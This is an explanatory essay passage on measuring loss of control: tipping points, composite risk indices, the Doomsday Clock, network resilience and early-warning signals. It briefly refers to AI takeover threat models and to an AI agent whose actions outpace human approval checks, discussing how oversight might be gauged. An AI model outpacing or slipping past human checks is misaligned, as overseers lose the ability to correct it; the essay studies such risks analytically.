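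When a system responds slowly, people have more time to reverse an overshoot, but they may not notice when it is too late to do so. According to the Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *Tipping points*, a melting Greenland ice sheet would not grow back even if the global temperature returned to its preindustrial level, and ice sheets respond over centuries to millennia. People may also regain skills much more slowly than they lose them. In the model in *The enrichment paradox*, a society that delegated its work to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. That figure depends on how slowly the model assumes lost skills can spread again, and a society that had kept good records and a few experts might recover much faster.

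### Which actions count?

A point of no return always depends on which means of avoiding the outcome are considered. The driver couldn't stop within 90 metres, but she might have swerved around the tree. Moving 2 metres sideways at 6 metres per second squared takes about 0.8 seconds, so she would have needed roughly 55 metres, including her reaction time. If the next lane was empty, she hadn't reached her point of no return when she saw the tree.

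The lake's boundary at 1.09 exists only because the committee insists on keeping the farms. If every farm closed and L fell to zero, even a lake at 1.3 would start to recover at once, though slowly. Alvarez and colleagues note that people outside the kernel can redefine the problem by relaxing their limits, allowing stronger measures or altering the lake itself.

The climate date is just as sensitive to the policies assumed. Aengenheyster and colleagues found that the point of no return would be 2035 if the renewable share rose by 2 percentage points a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5. With the slower rise, removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century would delay the date to 2042.

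The point of no return also depends on the goal. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point*, an opinion piece, argues that human decisions will always be the main influence on the climate and that describing a cliff encourages fatalism. This is compatible with the 2035 date, since people who had lost the chance to stay below 2°C could still choose between 2.5°C and 4°C. Shwom, Adams and colleagues object that the language of tipping points leads people to confuse temperature targets, which governments choose, with properties of the climate. The phrase "point of no return" can cause the same confusion if nobody says which goal is out of reach.

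The objection shows that a point of no return depends on the goal and the list of available actions, but it isn't arbitrary once people have settled both. For critical systems, the hard part is agreeing on the list. An official who wants to appear in control can pad it with drastic measures that no government would take, such as closing every farm in the district. The list should contain only actions that accountable people could order and complete in time, though people could still disagree widely about what a government would do in an emergency.

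### Known only afterwards

A driver can pass the point of no return before she sees the tree she will hit. An investigator may later work out where that point was from the skid marks, but too late to help her. People in charge of a bank or a power grid face the same difficulty because they don't know exactly how the system will behave or how well their remedies will work. If they can identify the point only in hindsight, no gauge can show that they have just passed it.

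It helps to estimate how likely an intervention is to succeed if it starts now, rather than look for a single point of no return. Suppose the driver can't tell how slippery the road is. There is a 70% chance that it is dry and the car needs 105 metres to stop, a 20% chance that it is damp and the car needs 130 metres, braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, and a 10% chance that it is wet and the car needs 180 metres.

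| Distance when she starts to react | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|
| 180 metres or more | 100% |
| 130 to 179 metres | 90% |
| 105 to 129 metres | 70% |
| Less than 105 metres | 0% |

She can use this table before she knows what the road is like. If she accepts a 67% chance, her point of no return is 105 metres from the tree. If she wants a 95% chance, it is 180 metres from the tree, and she reaches it 2.5 seconds sooner.

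Aengenheyster and colleagues treat the climate in the same way. Their 2035 date is based on accepting a one-in-three risk of missing the 2°C target. When they reduced the accepted risk to 5%, the date became 2022, 13 years earlier.

A high chance of safety still isn't the same as control. Suppose a car is sliding on ice and has a 40% chance of stopping on the verge, whatever the driver does with the wheel. Her influence is the difference that her best action makes:

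influence = P(safe with the best available action) − P(safe with no action)

For the sliding car, that is 40% − 40% = 0. Kokotajlo's definition concerns influence in this sense, since he asks when people lose the ability to reduce the risk *significantly*. Influence can also be lost gradually over several years, as he acknowledges, and he adds that the loss may already have begun. This fits the view of Chin and colleagues that control isn't all or nothing.

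Restating the point of no return as a probability lets people estimate it in advance, but the estimate is only as good as the evidence for it. Carmakers can measure thousands of emergency stops. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, suggests asking whether each institution that relies on AI could run for 72 hours without it, under stress and at short notice. A hospital that tried this every year could see its chances of managing without AI rise or fall before it had to. Nobody can rehearse the takeovers that Kokotajlo or Critch and Krueger describe, so any probability of stopping one depends almost entirely on the assumptions of whoever calculates it.

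## How many risks are combined into one number

A hospital can measure how much control it has kept over its wards by running a yearly drill without AI. A government that wants one figure for its hospitals, power grid and banks has to choose how to combine many such measurements, and the measurements alone don't determine that choice.

The usual guide to these choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes ten steps, from defining what to measure to presenting the results. None of them covers setting a danger line, because the handbook is mainly about ranking countries. Anyone who wants an index to signal lost control has to add that step.

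### Choosing the components

An index of practical control might include the time staff need to restart a failed power grid, or the share of automated bank decisions that somebody could reverse within a day. An index of threats would have different components, such as the number of nuclear warheads or the area under drought. The threat index could worsen while the control index improves, for example in a country where storms get worse every year but grid operators get better at handling them.

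The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) criticizes many annual risk reports for mixing single events with slow processes, and possible problems with existing ones. If an index adds a possible pandemic to an actual drought, its total doesn't measure either current harm or future risk.

Components can also overlap. In a European index of how ready firms were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Including both may count the same thing twice, but dropping one may lose information that the other doesn't capture. The OECD handbook advises index makers to consider both the correlation and what each component means.

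One method in the handbook replaces a missing value with the average of the known ones. In an index of control, a payment system that nobody had ever tried to stop would then get an average score for how easily people can stop it, even though their control of it is unverified.

### Putting them on one scale

Nobody can add minutes to megawatts, so the makers convert every measurement to a common scale. The most common method is called min-max:

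score = 10 × (x − worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose five waterworks could respond to a fault with 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 minutes to spare. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, they score 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. Then budget cuts make every response 15 minutes slower. Three of the five would now act too late, but all five keep the same scores if the index's makers recalculate the worst and best values each year.

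The makers can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale, for example at 0 for no time to spare and 10 for 20 minutes. The five works would then have scored between 5 and 9 before the cuts and between 0 and 1.5 afterwards. Fixed ends also prevent one extreme value from stretching the scale. Without them, a sixth works with 118 minutes to spare would set the top of the scale, and the other five would all score less than 1.

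A common alternative is to standardise each measurement by expressing how far it lies from the average in units of the typical spread. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that this doesn't help people compare years if the average and the spread have changed. A ranking of countries has a similar defect, because it might not change if every country lost control of its grid on the same day.

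The combined number also depends on how each measure is scaled. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which the OECD handbook uses as its running example, takes logarithms of telephone and electricity use, so each further increase adds less to a country's score. A similar curve might suit the time available to respond, because an extra ten minutes helps a waterworks with no time to spare more than one that already has an hour.

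### Weights on paper and in practice

The makers next decide how much each component counts. The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Most indices use equal weights, which can hide that nobody knows the right ones. Another method has experts divide 100 points among the components, though the handbook advises against it for more than about a dozen. The choice of weights can change the rankings. Among 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts had set by comparing components in pairs.

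A component's weight is also a poor guide to its influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates each lecturer by averaging scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. Teaching then has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the final rating, almost three times the 0.23 for publications.

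They found the same problem in published indices. For each component, they estimated how much the index's variance across countries or universities would fall if all of them had the same value for that component. The Sustainable Society Index gave 30% of its weight to "sustainable use of resources" and another 30% to "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would have removed about 64% of the variance, and holding the second constant would have removed about 6%. In most of the six indices they studied, no set of positive weights would have given the components the influence that the index's makers intended.

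This measure of influence works well for league tables, but it can understate rare dangers. A country's ability to restart its grid after a total blackout might score 9 every year for thirty years and so barely affect changes in the index, but losing that ability would still matter enormously.

### Two worlds and three rules

To combine the scores x₁ to xₙ, the makers can choose from several rules. With equal weights, the three simplest are:

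arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Suppose an index scores people's practical control of a power grid, a payment network and a water supply, each from 0 (none) to 10 (full). In World A, the grid scores 0.5 and the other two score 8. In World B, all three score 4. A combined score below the index's threshold counts as a loss of control.

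| Rule | World A | World B | Reported lost below 4.5 | Reported lost below 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 4 | B only | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 4 | Both | A only |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 4 | Both | A only |

People in World A have almost no control over their grid, but the arithmetic mean does not show this at either threshold because of *compensation*, where a good score on one component of an index offsets a bad score on another. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, so a two-point gain for the water supply cancels a two-point loss for the grid, while the minimum allows no compensation.

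The geometric mean limits compensation but does not eliminate it. Adding one point to World A's grid score would raise its mean from 3.2 to 4.6, while adding one point to its payments score would raise it only to 3.3. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 for this reason. But if World A improved its payments and water scores to 9.3 each, its geometric mean would rise just above 3.5 and it would no longer fall below the lower threshold, although nobody had repaired the grid.

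The geometric mean also depends on where the scale puts zero. If the makers score control from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, World A has scores of 1.5, 9 and 9, and World B has 5, 5 and 5. Their geometric means are then 4.95 and 5. The lower threshold also rises by one point, from 3.5 to 4.5, and World A now passes. The geometric mean therefore needs a scale where zero has a definite meaning, such as no control at all.

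Which world is worse depends on how the systems work. An arithmetic mean treats the effects of its components as separate. The OECD handbook gives an example where they aren't, in which several air pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of what each does alone. If World A's banks and water pumps need electricity, people who lose control of the grid may soon lose control of the banks and pumps too. If the three systems are independent and operators of each need a score of at least 4.5 to act in time, people have lost control of all three systems in World B but only one in World A.

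Some critics want to avoid compensation altogether. Giuseppe Munda, who supplied the handbook's material on combining scores, and Michela Nardo, one of its main authors, defend rules that do this in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (2009). The handbook's version compares countries in pairs, counts how many components favour each one, and picks the ranking with the most support across all the pairs.

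This stops a very high score on one component from offsetting failures on others, but it ignores the size of every difference. World A beats World B on two of the three components, so with equal weights it ranks higher, despite its grid. The method also only ranks the worlds and doesn't give each one a level, so it can't be used to set a danger threshold.

Using the minimum avoids this difficulty, and it suits cases where losing any one system would be a disaster. But it depends entirely on the lowest reading, which may be wrong. If each component has a 2% chance of wrongly reading below the threshold, and the errors are independent, an index of three components will wrongly fall below the threshold 6% of the time, and an index of 23 components will do so 37% of the time.

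### From a threshold to a date

A threshold only makes sense for the formula used to calculate the index. The geometric mean of a set of scores is never higher than their arithmetic mean. An agency that switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean and kept its old threshold could therefore report that people had lost control when only the formula had changed.

People often want to know when an index will cross its line. For an index of danger, in which higher is worse, the simplest estimate is:

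years to crossing = (threshold − index today) / rise per year

An index that stands at 60 and rises 2 points a year reaches a threshold of 70 in 5 years. If its makers had set the threshold at 75, it would take 7.5 years. If they know only that the index rises by between 1 and 3 points a year, reaching 70 could take from 3.3 to 10 years. If today's value might also be wrong by 3 points either way, the range widens to between 2.3 and 13 years.

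Even these ranges assume that the index keeps rising at a steady rate. Suppose it rises 2 points in the first year, and each later rise is a fifth smaller than the one before. The total rise approaches 10 points but never gets there, so the index never reaches 70. For the first year or two, few people could tell this path from the steady one.

Modellers often handle such doubts with *Monte Carlo* simulation, running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. If every rate between 1 and 3 points a year is equally likely, half the runs cross 70 within 5 years and 90% cross within 8.3 years. Raising the threshold to 75 changes those figures to 7.5 and 12.5 years. The simulation fairly represents the uncertainty about growth, but the index's makers still choose the threshold and whether to publish the 50% or the 90% date.

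### The Apocalypse Clock

The online model *Apocalypse Clock* includes all of these choices for its 23 threats. It is a personal project on GitHub and appears to have no published independent review.

The model rates each threat on six criteria: scale, urgency, acceleration, interdependence, irreversibility and governance failure. Only the last two relate closely to what people can still change, so the result is closer to measuring danger than practical control. The model then raises the scores of threats that other threats make worse. The user can set the strength of this effect, and the site carries a warning that high values can push scores to the top of the scale. The three domains of threat (civilisation, the biosphere and technology) have equal weight by default.

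The model combines the threats in four ways. The first lets low scores on some threats offset high scores on others. The second takes the highest threat score, which is equivalent to taking the minimum when scores measure control. The third gives weight to the links between threats, and the fourth, "Dynamic cascade", simulates threats triggering one another once enough are active.

Each threat also has its own threshold, based on a common "destabilization level" of 8.5 and kept between 7.8 and 9.2. The 8.5 figure is a convention, since nobody has observed a civilisation destabilising at that level. The choice of threshold can matter a lot for slow threats. A threat that scored 7 and rose by 0.1 a year would reach 7.8 in 8 years, 8.5 in 15 and 9.2 in 22.

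The site displays two main results, a stress index from 0 to 100 and a large highlighted year. The year comes from the cascade rule, which has its own threshold, not from when the index will reach "critical mass" at 70. It is the 90% date, by which nine in ten simulated runs have crossed the cascade rule's threshold. The model also calculates a 50% date and dates under the other rules, and the site could have highlighted any of these instead.

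The site describes the model as a "structured heuristic", roughly a systematic rule of thumb, and the year as "not a deterministic forecast, prophecy, or empirically measured probability of collapse". It compares the four rules, lets users change the weights and thresholds, and offers tests of which inputs affect the result most. According to the 2008 OECD handbook, very few studies of composite indicators had mentioned this kind of uncertainty.

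Such tests are useful, but they can only show how the answer depends on the inputs. If all four rules gave the same year, they might still be based on the same mistaken view of how civilisations fail. The handbook likewise says that a robust result from any index isn't enough without a sound theory of what the index measures.

### The Doomsday Clock

The much better-known Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947, has no formula. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and a board of experts sets the time every year after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 they chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) explains the decision by citing the arms race, record carbon dioxide levels, laboratory-made "mirror life", the military use of AI and the rise of autocracy, but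 it doesn't assign a weight to any of them.

The Doomsday Clock was set at 89 seconds to midnight in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), and at 85 seconds the following year. Nobody has defined what a second on this clock measures, so it would be meaningless to divide 85 by the 4 seconds lost in a year and predict a catastrophe in 2047. According to an article in The Conversation (2015), the Clock measures the "strong feeling of urgency" of the people who set it, rather than time, probability or distance. When a journalist asked members of the panel why anyone should believe them after 68 years without the world ending, they replied that they were not in the business of forecasting.

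The article also explains why a calculation might be no better. It estimates the chance of a nuclear war at 1.4% a year, based only on the fact that none had broken out since 1945, with a plausible range from 0.036% to 5.1%. The top of that range is about 140 times the bottom, and the article warns that even this range rests on doubtful assumptions. It suggests that simply calling the risk "unacceptably high" may be more honest.

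A board that relies on judgement can take account of a new danger before anyone has quantified it. But outsiders can't repeat its reasoning or check how much one danger contributed, as they can with a published formula. The board also still has to choose which dangers to include, and an article in Pearls and Irritations objects that the 2026 setting leaves out many of the forces pushing civilisation towards collapse.

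The components have also changed. *The Doomsday Clock and Existential Risks* (Sharma and Rathee, 2026) describes how the Clock began with nuclear weapons and later added climate change, biological risks and technologies such as AI. In 1984, during the Cold War, it stood at three minutes to midnight. It is closer now, but that doesn't show that nuclear war has become more likely, because the board now considers more kinds of danger.

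Midnight on the Doomsday Clock represents catastrophe, not loss of control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists actions governments could still take in 2026, such as resuming talks on nuclear arsenals and preventing the creation of mirror life, so its board evidently thinks governments still have some control at 85 seconds to midnight. The Clock doesn't mark the point after which those actions would be too late.

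## Whether one number can mark the boundary of control

The makers of the Doomsday Clock and the Apocalypse Clock set their danger lines by judgement or convention. For some systems, people know the governing equations and can instead calculate the point past which the system cannot recover. If they could do this for power grids, banks and hospitals together, an index threshold could match the point where people lose practical control.

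### The argument for a single number

The argument for a single threshold starts from the fact that the parts of critical systems affect one another. Sriwijaya Air flight 182 fell out of control shortly after take-off in January 2021. According to van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, faults had built up in the aircraft, its control systems reacted late and overcompensated, and no single component caused the accident. On this argument, the parts of such a system tend to move together as it nears breakdown, so a few variables can describe all of them. If one variable is enough, one well-chosen number can mark the boundary.

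The main support for this is a method that the network scientists Gao, Barzel and Barabási introduced in 2016. One of them sets it out in a series of slides (Barzel, in *Resilience of Complex Networks*). The method starts with an equation for every part of a network:

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the state of part i, F describes how that state changes by itself, Q describes how a neighbour affects the part, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from part j to part i. A network of 100 parts has 100 such equations and up to 10,000 link strengths.

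The obvious shortcut is to pretend that every part is average. This fails because well-connected parts have more influence, and most parts have neighbours who are better connected than they are. The method therefore averages over neighbours. If sⱼ is the total strength of the links into part j, the two numbers it needs are:

x = Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σ Aᵢⱼ

β = Σ Aᵢⱼsⱼ / Σ Aᵢⱼ

All the equations then collapse, approximately, into one:

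dx/dt = F(x) + β Q(x, x)

Suppose a disease spreads through a town where 900 people have 2 contacts each and 100 people have 22. An infected person infects each contact at a rate of 0.1 a week and recovers at a rate of 1 a week. The average person has 4 contacts, which gives 0.4 infections a week against 1 recovery, so the disease ought to die out. But the average *contact* has (900 × 2² + 100 × 22²) / 4,000 = 13 contacts, so β is 1.3. The single equation is then

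dx/dt = −x + 1.3x(1 − x)

and the disease persists. The threshold is β = 1, and it comes from the equation, not from a committee.

The method can also show a system passing a limit before it visibly fails. In *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks*, Laurence, Doyon and colleagues (2018) model species that support one another, such as plants and pollinators, using β for the strength of that support. With their parameter values, the community recovers from any loss as long as β is above about 8.3. If β falls to 6, the species are only about 9% less abundant, and a visitor would see nothing wrong. But a disaster that kills more than 95% of them now leaves the community stuck at about 2% of its healthy level. Barzel calls a system in this state "functional but not resilient".

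### Where the reduction fails

Gao, Barzel and Barabási assumed that well-connected parts don't seek each other out, that every part obeys the same F and Q, and that every link is positive. Tu, Grilli and colleagues (2016), in *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond*, found that these conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary. The method can work with a mixture of positive and negative links, but it can fail with purely positive ones if their strengths vary too much. For one class of random networks, they estimate the expected error as

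error ≈ ρσ² / Sμ²

where S is the number of parts, μ and σ are the mean and spread of the link strengths, and ρ is the correlation between the two directions of a link. In a network of 50 parts with a correlation of 0.3, the error is 0.6% if the spread equals the mean. If the spread is ten times the mean, it is 60%.

A gauge of control has more to fear from another of their findings, that the single equation can look stable when the full system isn't. Suppose two companies compete, and each one's size holds back its rival twice as much as itself:

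dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁ − 2x₂)

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂ − 2x₁)

Under the reduced equation, dx/dt = x(1 − 3x), both companies settle at one third. In the full equations, any lead grows until one company has driven out the other. The average doesn't reveal this instability because it is in the difference between the companies.

Laurence and colleagues used the network's structure to work out how much weight each part should get. They showed that the 2016 formula is a special case, suited to networks whose links form at random. A network in which every part connects only to a central hub needs two numbers, one for the hub and one for the rest. So does a network of plants and pollinators, because its links run only between the two groups.

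A single number describes networks made of separate clusters even less well. In one of their examples, each part of the first group links to 40% of its own group, and each part of the second links to 70% of its own, but parts in either group link to only 0.3% of the other. By their formula, the best single number gives the first group about 1% of the weight, so it would hardly change if that half of the network failed. A payment system and a water supply with few links between them might have this structure. A later review, *Compressing Complexity* (2026), also reports that the reduction loses accuracy in strongly clustered networks.

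Researchers are still working out when the method can be trusted. *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks* (2021) called the conditions for accuracy insufficiently clear. *Dimension Reduction of Higher-Order Dynamical Networks* (2026) found no general framework for telling when one equation is enough if three or more parts interact jointly. *Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks* (2026) reduces a network with both pairs and triples to one equation in one variable, but that equation keeps separate terms for the two kinds of link. The boundary therefore depends on the strengths of both kinds, so it is a line on a plot of the two strengths instead of a single value.

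None of this refutes the method, which works well for many dense, fairly uniform networks. But a country's critical systems are neither uniform nor random, and anyone applying the method to them would first have to specify F, Q and all the link strengths for its banks, ministries and hospitals.

### Flat thresholds and curved boundaries

With two measurements, the boundary between having and losing control is a line, straight or curved, on a graph. With three it is a surface, and with the Apocalypse Clock's 23 threats it would be a surface in 23 dimensions. A weighted sum with a fixed threshold always defines a flat surface, so it can match the real boundary everywhere only if that boundary is also flat and has the same tilt.

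One number can sometimes mark the boundary of control. At the waterworks, staff have 40 minutes in total to notice a fault, decide what to do and close the valve. The sum of these three times is an index with equal weights, and a threshold of 40 minutes marks the boundary exactly.

Now take three control rooms, each of which has to clear 12 alarms an hour:

| Control room | Operators | Alarms each clears per hour | Total cleared |
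|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Central | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| South | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Only Central keeps up. An index could add the number of operators to their speed, with any weights. Central's value in each column is exactly the average of the other two rooms' values, so its index is always the average of theirs. One of the failing rooms must therefore score at least as high as Central, so no choice of weights and threshold can separate Central from both failing rooms.

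A boundary can have corners as well as curves. If the only key to the waterworks' valve is lost, quicker testing won't restore control, even if it raises the average score. Using the lowest score instead of the average accounts for the missing key, but it would not work for the control rooms unless someone first multiplied the number of operators by their speed.

That multiplication gives the total number of alarms cleared, which is also a single number, and a threshold of 12 sorts the three rooms correctly. A single number can mark a boundary of any shape by being positive on one side and negative on the other. The objection therefore rules out fixed weighted sums, but not single numbers in general. However, finding the right number requires knowing how the parts work together, and the index was supposed to replace that knowledge.

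### Margins and symptoms

Engineers who have this knowledge can calculate how far a system is from instability. Van Beers and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring, which an automatic controller holds in place through a slow motor. The controller's *gain*, K, is how hard it pushes back for each unit of movement. If it pushes too hard, the delayed response arrives when the weight is already on its way back, and the swings grow. For a weight of mass 1, the highest stable gain is

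K(max) = (1 + dτ)(d + kτ) / τ − k

where d is the damping, k is the stiffness of the spring and τ is the motor's lag. With their values (d = 0.9, k = 0.8, τ = 5), the limit is 4.59. A controller with a gain of 3 has a margin of 1.59, and for this model that margin is exact. The weight's average position, by contrast, is zero whether the gain is 1 or 4, so it says nothing about how close the system is to trouble.

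The margin is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. If wear reduces the damping from 0.9 to 0.5, the limit falls to 2.35, and the controller that was safe at 3 now shakes the system apart. An engineer who still uses the old damping will report a comfortable margin of 1.59. Van Beers and colleagues think the standard engineering methods for proving that a system is safe all share this weakness, because they rely on models that damage can make wrong.

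A margin calculated from a correct model of the system can mark the boundary exactly, which an average of symptoms generally can't do. The calculation is often practical for a single machine or for one well-understood task on a power grid. Nobody has a good enough model of a whole country's combined systems, so an index of symptoms may be all that is available for them.

### The gap between AI capability and control

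Sienicki and Sienicki, who write the problem for AI as what AI systems can do minus what people can control, also consider a critical value for this gap. If G is the gap, control would be inadequate when

G(t) ≥ G(crit)

G(crit) is hypothetical and has no stated value. It would apply only to one set of safeguards against one kind of behaviour, and some uses of AI might need several such criteria.

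They reject scoring capability and control from 0 to 1 and subtracting control from capability. The resulting gap can change just because a scale does. Suppose capability scores 0.6 and control scores 0.7, which gives a gap of −0.1. If the index's makers then add harder tests and double the top of the capability scale, the same AI scores 0.3 on capability and the gap becomes −0.4, so control appears to have improved when only the scale has changed.

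Capability would have to be measured by the demands it places on a safeguard. For instance, if an AI agent takes 200 actions an hour that need approval and the staff can properly check 150, the gap is 50 checks an hour. This gap has a clear meaning, and its critical value is zero. But it covers only one safeguard, and adding it to a gap in cybersecurity would bring back the problem of combining different units. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a total would let strength in one safeguard offset weakness in another.

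If the gap starts below a justified critical value, that value stays fixed, and the gap doesn't grow, then the gap is certain to stay below it. These conditions are demanding. A new tool or wider permissions, for example, could change the safeguards an AI system needs, and so change the critical value. Even a validated crossing of that value would show that control was deficient, not that a catastrophe would follow.

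A stronger link between crossing and catastrophe appears in Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a short theoretical paper with no data from AI systems. Some quantity α, perhaps computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random around a critical value. Below that value the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be huge. The paper's theorem equates the chance of a loss greater than y with the chance that α exceeds the critical value by at least an offset, η(y):

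P(loss > y) = P(α ≥ α(crit) + η(y))

The theorem assumes that the offset shrinks towards zero as y grows. For extreme losses, the chance of disaster would then be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, so limiting the chance of crossing would also limit the chance of disaster.

Perrier's own main example doesn't fit this assumption. In it, the new state moves away from the old one as the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to that movement, a loss twice as large requires α to go four times as far past the threshold, so the offset grows. A system that has only just crossed suffers a small loss. The model still supports a weaker but useful conclusion. It has no losses below the threshold, so the chance of crossing is an upper limit on the chance of a disaster. Perrier doesn't identify a real quantity that behaves like α, so someone would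 still have to find one.

### Watching how a system recovers

Another approach is to measure how a system responds to small disturbances, rather than the level of an index. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and when the bowl is flat it doesn't return at all. Many systems also recover more slowly near a tipping point, which scientists call *critical slowing down*. A 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought the evidence together and made the idea widely known.

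Nobody has to nudge the system on purpose, because everyday shocks do it all the time. Suppose a system recovers from small random shocks at a rate λ. The correlation between each reading and the next, known as the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, and the variance of the readings are then

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

variance = (noise strength) / 2λ

where Δt is the time between readings. If the system recovers at a rate of 1 a day, daily readings have an autocorrelation of 0.37. If the rate drops to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90 and the variance becomes ten times as large. An observer could notice both changes without knowing the system's equations.

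Van Beers and colleagues, who include Scheffer, tested this on small drones with four propellers. Their main drone, which flew itself, regularly shot upwards out of control when they cut about 30% off the tip of a single propeller blade. In demanding flights, this sometimes happened at 15%. They recorded 247 flights of about a minute each, with 0%, 10% or 15% damage to one propeller at a time. The drone hovered, flew in circles or flew around the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. They calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds.

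The autocorrelation rose with the damage. When the median values for each rotor in each flight were compared, a damaged drone's value was higher than an undamaged drone's 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15% damage. Chance would give 50%. Both results were statistically significant, even though the drone with 10% damage flew almost exactly the same path as a healthy one. The readings also reflected unplanned differences between rotors, probably caused by the heavy battery at the back and one motor that ran 5°C hotter than the rest.

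A second drone, with a human pilot and different software, could still hover at 55% damage. A threshold of 30% damage would be about right for the first drone and far too cautious for the second, although they had similar parts. In both, the autocorrelation rose as the damage got worse. The comparison is a good argument for watching behaviour.

It is much less clear that the method could give a useful warning. When healthy drones were compared with drones that had 10% damage, the healthy drone still gave the higher reading about two times in five. Van Beers and colleagues didn't set an alarm threshold, count false alarms or measure lead time. None of the 247 flights ended in a crash, so they don't show how the readings change in the seconds before control is lost. Van Beers and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't measure how far away the limit is or identify the cause of the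 trouble. It needs readings from a healthy system for comparison, and if the supposedly healthy system is already close to its limit, the readings may not change any further.

The drone's software is part of the system that produced these readings, so they reflect how well the software steers. That makes them a better gauge of control than most indices. But they don't show whether an accountable person is in control. A drone that had stopped obeying its owner could still get a perfect score by recovering from every gust of wind.

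### When slowing down misleads

The method works only when a system approaches its limit gradually. The *Titanic* showed no sign of slower recovery before it hit the iceberg, because nothing was wrong with its ability to float. A sudden cyberattack on a healthy power grid would be just as hard to foresee this way.

Conditions can also change too fast for anyone to measure the slowdown. When the autocorrelation is near 0.5, an estimate of it from 300 readings has a typical error of about 0.05, and an estimate from 50 readings has a typical error of about 0.12. The drone's software supplied 300 readings in 0.6 seconds. An institution that produces one useful figure a year would need 50 years to supply 50 readings, but it might lose control in five years.

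False positives are a subtler problem. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers often test the method on historical systems chosen because they collapsed. They simulated a system that was not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs in which it collapsed by chance. These runs often showed the supposed warning signs, because a system usually has to drift a long way in one direction before a chance collapse, and a long drift looks like slow recovery. Boettiger and Hastings compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a lawyer confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence.

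Variance can also rise in a system that recovers as quickly as ever. For example, stronger storms will make the load on a power grid swing more widely. Autocorrelation helps to distinguish stronger storms from slower recovery, unless the storms have also started to last longer.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict a date of collapse from critical slowing down concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation. These currents carry warm water north near the surface and return cold water south at depth, and they keep north-western Europe much milder than it would otherwise be. Continuous measurements of the circulation go back only to 2004, so in 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, fitted a simple model with a tipping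 point, and extended it forwards. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

Extending a trend like this is very sensitive to small errors. In the simplest kind of tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls steadily to zero as conditions steadily worsen. Suppose the rate was 1 a century ago and is 0.8 now. Its square has fallen from 1 to 0.64, so it will reach zero in another

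0.64 / 0.36 × 100 = 178 years

The answer is 129 years if the rate today is really 0.75, and 426 years if it is 0.9. If the rate itself, rather than its square, falls steadily, the original figure of 0.8 gives 400 years. Nobody could distinguish these cases using a century of noisy temperatures.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues made this case in detail in 2024. They objected that the Ditlevsens' model might be too simple, that temperatures in one patch of ocean might not represent the whole circulation, and that the early records have large gaps. Ships took far fewer measurements in the 1870s than they do now, and the methods for filling the gaps can change the variance and autocorrelation. When Ben-Yami's team applied the Ditlevsens' approach to different temperature records and stand-ins for the circulation, the predicted dates ran from 2050 to 8065.

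This is a strong objection to the date, but it doesn't show that the circulation is safe, and Ben-Yami and colleagues didn't claim it was. A range of six thousand years is useless to a government, but evidence that a system is recovering more slowly could still justify watching it more closely.

Results from models that represent the ocean's physics are also inconclusive. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme warming or a large influx of fresh water into the North Atlantic. The circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In the same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that extend beyond 2100 and found that the deep circulation in the north eventually shut down in every run with very high emissions. The two results are partly compatible, since a weak circulation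 may persist after its northern, heat-carrying part has gone, and Drijfhout's group looked much further ahead.

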